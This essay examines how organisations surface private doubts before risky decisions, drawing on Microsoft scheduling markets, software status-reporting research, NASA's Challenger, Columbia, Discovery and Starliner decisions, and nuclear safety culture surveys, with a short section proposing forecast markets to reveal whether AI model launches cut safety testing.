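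Part of the trouble was that everyone saw the market price at the same moment, so a director learned about a delay together with the whole team and had no time to prepare a plan. Berg thought it very easy to make an accurate forecast that alienates the people who need it. Good project managers also resisted treating the schedule as something to predict, because they saw it as something they controlled. Nobody was interested in a market while a project was on time, and once it was late they were too busy for one.

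Managers also worried that forecasting a delay could cause one. Wolfers told King (2006), in *Workers, Place Your Bets*, that when everybody knows a project is behind, "Everyone jumps off a sinking ship." Berg raised a more specific worry, that one team member could conceivably delay a project into a later month and so change which contract won. The $50 at stake seems unlikely to motivate sabotage, but raising the stakes to attract traders would make it more tempting.

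In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, Hanson (2007) found it striking that markets helped most with scheduling, yet managers showed so little interest. He listed eight possible explanations, including the staff time markets take and managers' wish for room to fudge a date, and proposed coding real cases to see which explanation fitted best. The early closure at Microsoft suggests that managers wanted room to fudge, but the groups that drifted away may have found the markets not worth the time.

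### Why the official report was wrong

At Microsoft, the people doing the work knew that November was unrealistic, but the director did not. Andrew Snow and Mark Keil, who study software projects, identify two points where such a failure can occur. A project manager may misjudge how the project is going, and she may then slant what she reports.

Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, modeled these two steps using the green, yellow and red ratings common in project reports. They asked five experts how often projects at different levels of risk were in trouble and how often managers misjudged this, then calculated what executives would hear with different amounts of shading. In their results, managers were too optimistic even before they shaded anything, and executives could receive reports very different from the true state of the project.

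Suppose 100 projects are in serious trouble, and managers recognise the trouble in 70 of them but report it honestly in only 60 per cent of those. Executives would learn of 42. Even if managers honestly reported all the trouble they recognised, executives would still miss 30 projects. Drawing out private doubts helps when managers recognise trouble but don't report it. When managers don't recognise the trouble, it helps only if someone else has seen it.

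People can make mistakes at the first step without being dishonest. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, found that people's plans for finishing a task normally resemble the best case. Participants who were asked to describe how things might go badly largely disregarded those scenarios in their predictions. Asking a launch team to imagine what could go wrong may therefore do little to improve its estimate of the launch date.

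Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers for *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* and found that they biased their status reports 60 per cent of the time. The bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so about 40 reports in every 100 made the project look better than the manager believed it was, and about 20 made it look worse, perhaps to win extra time or staff.

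Snow and colleagues then put these figures into a model like the earlier one. They estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of the biased reports were accurate, and only because a manager's deliberate pessimism happened to offset her mistaken optimism. They found no significant difference between high-risk and low-risk projects, so executives could not count on more honesty about the riskier ones. The 60 per cent comes from managers' own accounts, and they may understate how often they bias their reports. The accuracy estimate is less certain, because it also depends on assumptions about how often managers misjudge their projects.

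Managers shade their reports partly because of the mum effect, a reluctance to pass on bad news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970, after finding that people were less willing to relay bad news than good news even when they had no part in causing it. H. Jeff Smith, Keil and Gordon Depledge tested a version for software projects in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001). Participants played someone on a failing project, and the researchers varied how much damage the failure would do and whether anyone had behaved wrongly. Both affected whether participants thought they ought to report the problem. So people find it easiest to keep quiet about an ordinary delay, with no scandal and no obvious victim. The participants risked nothing by speaking up, though, and real employees with a boss to face may be even less willing to report problems.

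How selectively project managers report to an executive depends on the executive's power, how much they trust the executive, and how well the executive communicates. Hanson cites research suggesting that, before a project starts, bosses prefer software managers who give low estimates because they see a low estimate as a sign of ability. A manager who won the job by promising to finish in November then has a strong reason not to admit in September that the work will take until February.

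Even when someone does speak up, the person in charge may not act, which researchers call the deaf effect. *Blowing the Whistle on Troubled Software Projects* (2001), based on Keil and Daniel Robey's interviews with information systems auditors, describes managers who ignored auditors' warnings. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson, participants who got bad news from a more credible source saw more risk in the project and were less willing to continue it. So the same warning may have less effect when it comes from a junior engineer than from someone whose job is to give warnings.

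A market can get around the mum effect because traders don't have to confront anyone, but it does much less to counter the deaf effect. The director at Microsoft was annoyed, but the problem came to light. Whoever closed the other market early chose not to learn what further trading would have shown. Hanson told King that a company that asks such a question had "better want to know the answer".

### Asking about a model's release date

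AI developers could copy much of this, because their release dates are a few weeks or months away, their staff know things that the plan leaves out, and everyone can see whether a launch happened. King reports that Microsoft also ran markets on when a feature would work, when a project would be ready for testing and how many bugs people would report. For a model, the equivalent questions might be when monitoring will go live, or how many serious red-team findings will still be open a week before launch. A company that asked six such questions about each of five releases in a year would have 30 scored forecasts by the end of it. It could then compare the accuracy of its staff's forecasts with that of simply adding the usual delay to the official date.

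The most important difference is how a team can meet its deadline. At Microsoft, the programmers had to get the software working before anyone could use it. An AI developer can often launch a working model on time by testing it less, as OpenAI did when it compressed its testing of GPT-4o in 2024. Shorter testing makes an on-time launch more likely, so traders betting only on whether the model will launch by Thursday would see it as a reason to bet yes.

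The company could instead offer three contracts, of which exactly one will pay:

- The model launches by Thursday, with every listed test complete on the version being released.
- The model launches by Thursday, with at least one listed test missing, shortened or run only on an earlier version.
- The model launches later, or not at all.

Suppose the prices settle at 15, 60 and 25 cents. A question about the date alone would have shown a reassuring 75 per cent chance of launching on time. With three contracts, the chair can see that most of that 75 per cent comes from traders expecting the team to cut testing. Before trading begins, the company has to fix the list of tests and how long each should run. If a manager later drops a test from the plan, it should still count as missing. Somebody who isn't responsible for the launch date should settle the contracts from the test records. The question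 should also say whether "launch" means wide use inside the company or release to the public, because the tests may need to finish before wide internal use begins.

Deciding who may trade is harder. The people running the tests know most about whether the tests will finish, but some of them could also delay a test and collect on the third contract. The company could bar them, as General Electric considered doing with people who had proposed ideas, but it would then lose its best-informed traders. Keeping prizes small and recording who caused each delay seems a better compromise. The record need not show how anyone bet.

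The evaluator from the imaginary launch meeting knows that the biology tests used an earlier version of the model, and can buy the second contract if nobody plans to repeat them. The chair could see from the price that staff expect a gap in the testing, but not whether the gap is dangerous or whether the full list of tests would have been enough.

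## NASA launch decisions: written estimates and recorded dissent

A prediction market can't settle whether a gap in testing is dangerous, because that is a matter of judgement. Before every space shuttle flight, NASA asked named engineers and managers questions of this kind and had them sign their answers. When flights went wrong, investigators published what many of them had believed and whom they had told.

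### The night before Challenger

NASA's flight readiness review worked upwards through four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's centres checked the certificates and reported to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. The last step was a conference led by Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight. He held the one for the shuttle Challenger on 15 January 1986. A smaller management team took over for the last two days before a launch, and officials encouraged anyone with a new problem to report it.

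Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a seal had failed in flight, the agency placed a restriction on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the restriction or the waivers. The paperwork for Challenger's reviews was several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem.

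On 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Robert Ebeling, at Thiokol's plant in Utah, called his colleagues together when he heard it. The coldest earlier launch had been a year before, with seals that Thiokol calculated were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had got past the first O-ring in both boosters, leaving blackened grease along an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of another.

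Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the hardware, thought cold was part of the cause. Cold hardens rubber, and he compared a cold O-ring to a brick pushed into a crack where a sponge should go. Cold also thickens the grease. Both effects slow the ring, which has to seal quickly because rising pressure opens the joint slightly just after ignition. Bench tests showed that a seal was likely in the first 170 milliseconds and less likely after that. If the first ring was slow, the second might no longer be able to take over.

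The evidence that cold made the seals less reliable was thin, though. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, although Boisjoly thought the traces from that flight were much fainter. When asked to quantify the danger, he couldn't, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness". Mulloy pointed to two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed, although the tests didn't use a real joint.

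At a teleconference that began at 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's booster programme manager, then asked for five minutes off the line.

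Thiokol deliberated for half an hour. About ten engineers sat with four managers, and the most senior manager, Jerry Mason, said that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. Boisjoly could not remember any engineer speaking in favour of the launch.

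Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy, listening at Marshall, learned only that there were no objections. The Thiokol engineers had already objected and been overruled. Pluralistic ignorance can't explain their silence, because they had spent the afternoon agreeing with one another. Boisjoly testified that he saw no point in doing more, because he accepted that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide.

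Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Every earlier review had required Thiokol to show that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The side that has to prove its case will lose when the evidence is as incomplete as Boisjoly's was. The managers had hardly any new data, though Mason recalled one point that had not come across earlier, a set of tests in which O-rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed.

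### What the senior managers heard

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone about the rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument that had just ended. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had recommended informing Aldrich that afternoon, but Reinartz had decided not to. Mulloy later told the Commission that the argument was a matter for his level of management, which had resolved it, and that the launch violated no criteria.

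At five the next morning, Reinartz and Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Thiokol's head of engineering had formally recommended against launching the night before, but Lucas heard of this only as a past concern among some people. He was outside the chain of launch approval and did not pass the information on. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died.

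Lucas testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Lucas's answer deserves some caution, because after seven deaths nobody would want to say he would have gone ahead anyway. But Moore, the official with the authority to act on the engineers' objection, never had the chance to weigh it.

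### A known risk or a lowered standard

One explanation is that Thiokol's managers understood the danger and accepted it for business reasons. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, some critics contend that the managers were worried about a bid for a new booster contract. Others suspected political pressure to launch before the president's State of the Union address later that day, but nobody proved it.

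The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers did not believe they were gambling. Over several years, they and the engineers had come to accept a departure from their own standards because it kept happening without disaster, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. When an early flight came back with a damaged O-ring, engineers studied it, decided that the joint still had some margin and approved the next flight. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each decision followed NASA's procedures and seemed reasonable to the people who made it. By 1986, Vaughan argued, both sides were used to settling such questions with measurements, and Boisjoly's reading of the soot did not meet their usual standard of proof.

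Some of the testimony supports her. Boisjoly had taken his main chart unchanged from an earlier briefing in Washington, where it gave the reasons for continuing to fly. Before Challenger's flight, officials noted that the worst erosion on the cold flight a year earlier was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, thought this absurd. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he pointed out that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

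Some engineers had not grown used to the damage, however. In a lecture, Feynman (1987) recalled letters in which engineers wrote "HELP!" and "This is a RED ALERT!" Vaughan's account is most convincing about the years before the launch and about why Marshall's managers found the 53°F limit so strange. It also fits Mulloy's silence towards Aldrich, since Mulloy was following the reporting rules as he understood them. It explains less about the half hour at Thiokol when managers overruled a clear objection from their own engineers.

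When managers knowingly override objections, objectors need a way to reach someone higher up. But nobody will use it if the whole group has lowered its standard, because nobody will have a doubt to report. Staff who have released four AI models with the same unexplained test failure could truthfully say in an anonymous poll that they aren't worried about the fifth. To detect the lowered standard, someone would have to compare the failure with the standard the company set before the first release, or ask people who took no part in the earlier decisions.

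### Four slips of paper

Feynman went to Marshall to ask about the shuttle's main engines because he wanted to know whether the gap between engineers and managers existed only for the boosters. He met with several engineers and one manager, Judson Lovingood, who had earlier wanted to inform Aldrich. They had prepared a 123-page presentation and covered 20 pages in two hours. Feynman then asked whether engineers and management disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. Lovingood said, "No, of course not," and added that he had trained as an engineer himself.

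Feynman then asked each person to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of its engines. By his account, the three engineers wrote, in different technical forms, about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote "Cannot quantify" and listed the studies and checks NASA used to determine reliability. When Feynman told him he had weaseled, Lovingood said he was 100 per cent confident. The engineers' jaws dropped. He corrected himself to 100 per cent "minus epsilon", and when Feynman asked what epsilon was, Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

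People often retell this as 1 in 100 from the engineers against 1 in 100,000 from management. Those figures come from the opening of Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, where they are estimates of the chance of losing the whole shuttle. The higher one matches the view of Louis Ullian, a range safety officer who had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives so that ground control could destroy it if it fell towards a city. Ullian counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and allowed for the extra care taken with a crewed vehicle. NASA's leaders told him the chance was 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that, at that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

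The appendix also gives estimates for the engines alone, from more people than were in the room.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a flight to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers were not united against management. The engine manufacturer's engineers were about 30 times more optimistic than Marshall's, and the most pessimistic estimate came from someone outside both organisations. Similarly, long-serving engineers who had no part in a project corrected Google's optimistic prices.

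Writing estimates on slips of paper took a few minutes and revealed a 500-fold difference that two hours of presentation had not. Everyone had to answer before seeing anyone else's figure, so the engineers could not adjust theirs to suit Lovingood. They also didn't have to contradict him directly, just after he had said there was nothing to disagree about. Because all four answered the same question, Feynman could compare the slips, and the one without a number stood out. He made Lovingood, the manager, give a figure too, whereas in the Challenger teleconference only the objectors had been pressed for figures.

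Writing a number on a slip is also easier than writing a memo. At Kennedy Space Center, Feynman met workmen who had noticed many problems with the boosters and had ideas for fixing them. They had to report everything in writing, many wrote poor memos, and few people paid attention.

Feynman's test covered only four people, and he ran it after an accident, with a presidential commission's authority behind him and no launch at stake. The slips were not anonymous, and the engineers' near-identical answers may have come from a figure their office already used. If so, the engineers were not hiding a private doubt, and the slips showed only that management used a different number. Feynman found no such gap in the group responsible for the shuttle's computers, where engineers and managers communicated well and kept to their standards.

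The shuttle flew 135 missions and was lost on two of them. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as Ullian estimated, two or more losses would happen about 39 per cent of the time. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about one in a million. So management's figure was badly wrong and Ullian's was reasonable. The estimates on the slips are harder to check. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle, but even if the chance of that was 1 in 200 per flight, there would be no such loss in 135 flights about half the time.

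### Columbia's reforms

The second loss was Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Foam insulation from the external fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Engineers tried to get pictures of the damage during the flight, but managers did not pursue them. Michael Roberto, who studies how leaders make decisions, investigated the accident with Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer. Roberto (2026) recalls in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* that they concluded that organisations and their leaders sometimes actively play down ambiguous threats, and that Columbia's technical experts had found it hard to express dissent.

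The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Before Challenger, Mulloy had managed the boosters and had also waived the launch restriction on them. Under the Board's plan, a project manager in his position would have needed agreement from someone not responsible for the schedule to waive a restriction. NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, and later set up separate lines of authority for safety and crew health.

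NASA also wrote a formal dissent procedure into its rules for managing space flight programmes. A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and register a formal dissent. Someone who formally dissents asks for the objection to be recorded and for higher management to decide. Both sides write down the facts and their positions and present them to the next level of management, and the dispute can go as far as the head of the agency. NASA (2024) says that people present any formal dissents at its final readiness review.

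If such a procedure had existed in 1986 and covered contractors, Boisjoly could have accepted his managers' right to decide and still sent his objection to Aldrich. An option between agreement and formal dissent also helps, because someone with a moderate doubt can record it without starting a fight. But people with serious doubts may choose this milder option because it carries less personal risk. Formal dissenters have to give their names, so the procedure protects them less well than it protects their objections.

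### Two "no-go" votes on Discovery

The most public test of the new arrangements was STS-121, Discovery's July 2006 mission and the second shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia. The fuel tank still had ice-frost ramps, which are foam coverings that keep ice from building up on metal brackets. Engineers feared that pieces could break off and strike the shuttle. Spaceflight Now reported that no earlier shuttle had flown with a system that NASA formally classified as an "unacceptable risk".

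The readiness review ended on 17 June. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted "no-go" and declined to concur when they signed the certificate of flight readiness. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a propulsion engineering group with staff from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable and warned that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

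O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the flight, but they said in a joint statement published by NASA (2006) that they did not think the foam threatened the crew's safe return. They explained in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* that if foam damaged the shuttle, the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for a rescue flight.

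Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, cleared the launch. He partly disputed their estimate, disagreeing that the foam was a "probable/catastrophic" threat, the worst pairing of likelihood and harm (Harwood, 2006, *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*). He was also willing to accept a risk that they were not. The government had told NASA to finish the space station and retire the shuttle by 2010, and Griffin said this meant taking some risks with the programme, according to Spaceflight Now. A long delay would have pushed more flights towards the deadline. Engineers can estimate how likely the foam is to destroy a shuttle, but the head of the agency should decide whether finishing the station justifies that risk.

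NASA officials then argued about what the two votes meant. In a post-review briefing that SpaceRef transcribed, an official said both men were no-go "but they do not object to us flying". John Shannon, a shuttle manager, told Spaceflight Now that the press had somewhat mischaracterised the two men's objections. He said the engineers had answered yes when asked whether they would change the ramps, but that after they heard Griffin's reasons there was "just about 100 percent agreement that yes, we understand".

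Someone can understand a decision and still disagree with it, and officials who had just approved a launch had good reason to make the objections sound mild. O'Connor and Scolese may have felt some of that pressure too, since they issued their statement two days after the administrator had committed himself. But the refuge and the rescue flight were real plans, which gave them a specific reason to oppose the ramps without opposing the flight. A form with separate lines for the ramps and the launch would have avoided much of the confusion.

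Discovery lifted off on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. The safe landing is very weak evidence about who was right. Suppose the objectors' view implied a 1 in 50 chance that foam would destroy the shuttle on any one flight, and Griffin's implied 1 in 1,000. A safe flight would be 98 per cent likely on their view and 99.9 per cent likely on his. Someone who gave each view a 50 per cent chance of being correct before the launch should give the objectors' view a 49.5 per cent chance after the landing. Later safe flights don't settle the question either, because NASA went on to redesign the ramps.

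The objections did not change the decision, but Griffin knew about them in June 2006, whereas Aldrich and Moore had not known about the objections to launching in January 1986. Griffin also had to defend his choice in public. Neither objector seems to have suffered for objecting. O'Connor remained head of safety for another five years, and Scolese became NASA's acting administrator in 2009. But they were two of the agency's most senior officials, and their jobs required them to object when they saw a problem. A junior engineer at a contractor would have had much less protection.

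### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether to bring the astronauts home in Starliner or have them wait for a SpaceX capsule.

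Rumours of formal dissents spread, but officials quoted in The Space Review said there had been nothing to dissent from because NASA had not yet made a decision. At the readiness review on 24 August, the NASA representatives voted unanimously to bring Starliner back empty, although SpaceNews reported that two of the officials involved called the decision very close. NASA's reasons included a "lack of expert concurrence", so disagreement among experts now counted against putting people on board, which reversed the rule that had worked against Boisjoly.

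Starliner landed safely and empty in September, and the astronauts returned with SpaceX in March 2025. During Starliner's descent, a thruster failed, leaving only one working thruster to control movement in one direction. Investigators later wrote that losing that one too would have killed a crew.

NASA published a 312-page investigation in February 2026. Its account of the debate drew on 66 interviews with staff, from line engineers to senior managers, and was much harsher than what officials had said in 2024. In a passage that Roberto reproduces, the investigators wrote that leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme had kept signalling that they were ready to bring the crew home in Starliner. Many staff took this to mean that the leaders had made up their minds. One interviewee remembered people saying "Why bother?" and "He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

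The technical authorities that NASA had created after Columbia felt that programme leaders undervalued or ignored their views, and the programme did the extra analysis only after higher officials stepped in. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some staff thought NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Lund had described the same reversal 38 years earlier. Joey Roulette of Reuters reports that other interviewees recalled yelling in meetings, and that one told investigators, "There wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA officials also hesitated to challenge Boeing because they feared it might leave the programme.

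The unanimous vote and the complaints may be consistent, because they concern different parts of the summer. NASA did not make a decision until late August, so before then staff had nothing to formally dissent from. They were arguing in daily meetings about which tests to run and how to interpret the data, and the outcome of those arguments would shape the evidence presented at the final review. The meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case the decision was made there. The investigators found that matters improved after Boeing changed some key people and leaders recognised that they should have done more to keep the debate respectful.

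The interviews have limits as evidence. People gave them after NASA had rejected Starliner for the return, when it had become easier to say they had always had doubts. The passages that NASA's critics quote most often describe what "some" or "many" people felt, without giving numbers. Jared Isaacman, the administrator who released the report, was criticising decisions made under a predecessor, although the investigators had finished their work before he took office. But Steve Stich, one of the officials who called the debate civil in 2024, managed the programme that the investigators faulted. The complaints are specific and come from several parts of NASA, and SpaceQ (2026) notes that survey respondents also gave low ratings to how the teams worked together.

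Schedule pressure built up long before the flight. For 41 months of the preceding five years, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes Isaacman's letter to staff, which cites more than thirty scheduled launch attempts and a widespread belief that the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* concluded that NASA had accepted unrealistic schedules because it was overconfident in Boeing. Staff who doubted the date or the thrusters had to persuade the same managers, and a team that is always a few months from launch rarely has time for a longer test.

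NASA was also slow to admit that anything serious had happened. It first let the commercial crew programme investigate itself. According to the inspector general, it took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, which requires an independent review. Isaacman said concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the delay. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, argued that declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide how the crew came home.

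## Anonymous safety surveys in nuclear power

A safety culture survey is a staff questionnaire, usually anonymous, about how an organisation treats safety. Nuclear plants in the United States survey their workers while the reactors are running, hoping to notice trouble early, whereas NASA's investigators surveyed staff after Starliner's flight had gone wrong.

Two accidents led the industry to these surveys. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, an investigation for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American plants, concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were "management problems" rather than faulty hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" in its assessment of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Nuclear accidents are too rare for a company to judge its safety by counting them, and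 staff opinion looked like a possible early warning of problems.

### What a survey asks

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analysed a summer 2010 survey of 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the country's operating plants. Invitations went by e-mail to 6,333 randomly chosen workers, about 100 at each site, and 2,876 gave usable answers.

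Workers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", and another was "Decision-making at this site reflects a conservative approach to nuclear safety". Others were about whether the station rewarded people for reporting problems, and whether respondents were afraid to tell a supervisor about their own mistakes. The final version had 60 statements in nine groups. The group on willingness to raise concerns largely overlaps with psychological safety.

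The average score was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Statements about management's commitment to safety scored lowest, at 5.07. Statements about the respondent's own duties, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", scored 6.54, and these scores had little connection with how well a plant performed. Nearly everyone agrees with a statement like that, so statements about the workplace are more informative than statements about the respondent.

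The survey was not fully anonymous. The organisers sent reminders to people who had not answered, so they could tell who had. The survey also asked for each person's plant and work group, which could narrow a response down to a few people. For example, only about 3 per cent of respondents worked in chemistry, or one or two people at a typical site. About half of those invited did not respond, and the most worried workers may have been among them.

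### Davis-Besse

The cooling water at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, contains boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks. For several years before 2002, staff found dried acid on the lid of the reactor vessel, and rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors. Managers treated both as routine maintenance. In 2001 the NRC asked plants to check for cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), wanted to delay the check until its refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002, but the NRC let the reactor run only until 16 February.

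Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining there to hold back the cooling water. After its own investigation, FENOC blamed managers for concentrating on production and doing the minimum that regulators required.

FENOC surveyed the plant's staff in August 2002, March 2003 and November 2003, and compared the results in a presentation to the NRC (FENOC, 2003). All three surveys came after the discovery, so they don't measure whether staff felt able to speak up while the acid was leaking. They cover the period when the company was trying to repair its culture. FENOC reminded workers that they could go to an ombudsman or straight to the NRC's inspectors, and set up a database of reported problems for managers to review. A plant representative admitted to EHS Today, a trade magazine, that a similar system before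 2002 "wasn't strong enough".

In February 2004 the NRC concluded, partly from the surveys, that these changes had improved the plant's safety culture overall (NRC 2004). But several key groups of staff had answered some questions more negatively in November than in March. *Chillin’ at the NRC*, a post by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, says that 70 per cent of the workforce told an outside survey firm they felt free to raise concerns with management.

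The surveys mattered because the regulator, the NRC, was reading them and could keep the plant shut. FENOC had replaced the lid by late 2003, but the NRC wanted more progress on safety culture and did not allow a restart until spring 2004. In December 2003, it asked for more information about the November survey results. In August 2004, inspectors finished a special inspection of the fixes prompted by those results (NRC, 2004). FENOC later promised another survey within 30 days of a planned shutdown, to learn how staff thought managers had behaved during it.

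### Do the answers track safety?

Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC and Koves for the industry's own safety body, so they could compare each site's average score with detailed performance records. They used 11 measures from 2010, the year of the survey, and the same 11 from 2011. In the table, a negative correlation means sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems. An asterisk marks a correlation that would appear less than one time in 20 if there were no real link.

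| Measure of plant performance | Correlation, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider problem | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those concerning human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those concerning how the site finds and fixes problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring problems the site was slow to address | −0.23 | −0.26* |
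| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations pass that test, whereas about one would pass by chance. Many of the measures overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be, but it is still hard to dismiss. Three measures were linked to the survey in both years: emergency shutdowns, findings about how the site fixes problems, and chemical impurities.

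The links are modest. Squaring the correlations with asterisks shows that the two measures share about 7 to 20 per cent of their variation between sites. When Morrow and colleagues put all nine groups of statements into one analysis, the survey reliably predicted only complaints and chemical impurities a year later. But with nine predictors and 63 sites, that analysis could easily miss a real effect.

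Statements about willingness to raise concerns, which were the closest in the survey to private doubts, did worse than the survey as a whole. Six of their 22 correlations passed the test, compared with 13 for statements about management's commitment to safety. Staff may be unafraid to raise concerns but still have managers who do little about them.

Safety complaints to the NRC may also show whether staff trust their own company, since a worker who goes to the regulator may have given up on reporting the problem inside the plant. Sites where workers saw less of a questioning attitude among colleagues had more complaints in both years.

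Another survey worked even less well. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, by researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, reported that a scale designed to measure safety culture could not distinguish between groups within one plant that the researchers had expected to differ.

### Which came first, the gloom or the accident?

Staff may give gloomy answers because something has just gone wrong. The 2010 survey ran from June to August, so part of that year's trouble had already happened when people answered. This can't directly explain the 2011 results, which came after the survey. But an ageing pump might have caused trouble at a plant in 2009, gloomy answers in 2010 and more trouble in 2011. Ruling that out would take repeated surveys and adjusting for each plant's earlier record. Morrow and colleagues had one survey, and they say that it cannot establish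 cause.

Research from other industries offers slight evidence that gloom after accidents is not the main explanation. Morrow and colleagues describe a 2006 meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, in which Sharon Clarke compared safety climate (staff perceptions of how much their organisation values safety) with involvement in accidents. The average correlation was 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents and 0.35 in six that followed people forward from the survey. If gloom were the main explanation, the studies that looked back should have found the stronger link.

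Six studies are not many, and an accident can make later survey answers more favourable. Davis-Besse's operator overhauled its reporting system after it found the damage, and the NRC judged that the plant's culture had improved. A study that compared the 2002 damage with a late 2003 survey might therefore have understated how poor the culture was before the discovery. A five-year study of employees found that a group's safety climate predicted how motivated its members were to work safely, which in turn predicted how safely they behaved. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the next year, but climate alone did not.

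### No question about this reactor

None of the sample statements is about whether a particular reactor is safe to run next month. A worker at Davis-Besse could truthfully have agreed that she was not afraid to report mistakes without knowing that acid was eating through the reactor's lid. A reactor can also be sound even if its workers are frightened. Morrow and colleagues add that nobody has established what score counts as healthy.

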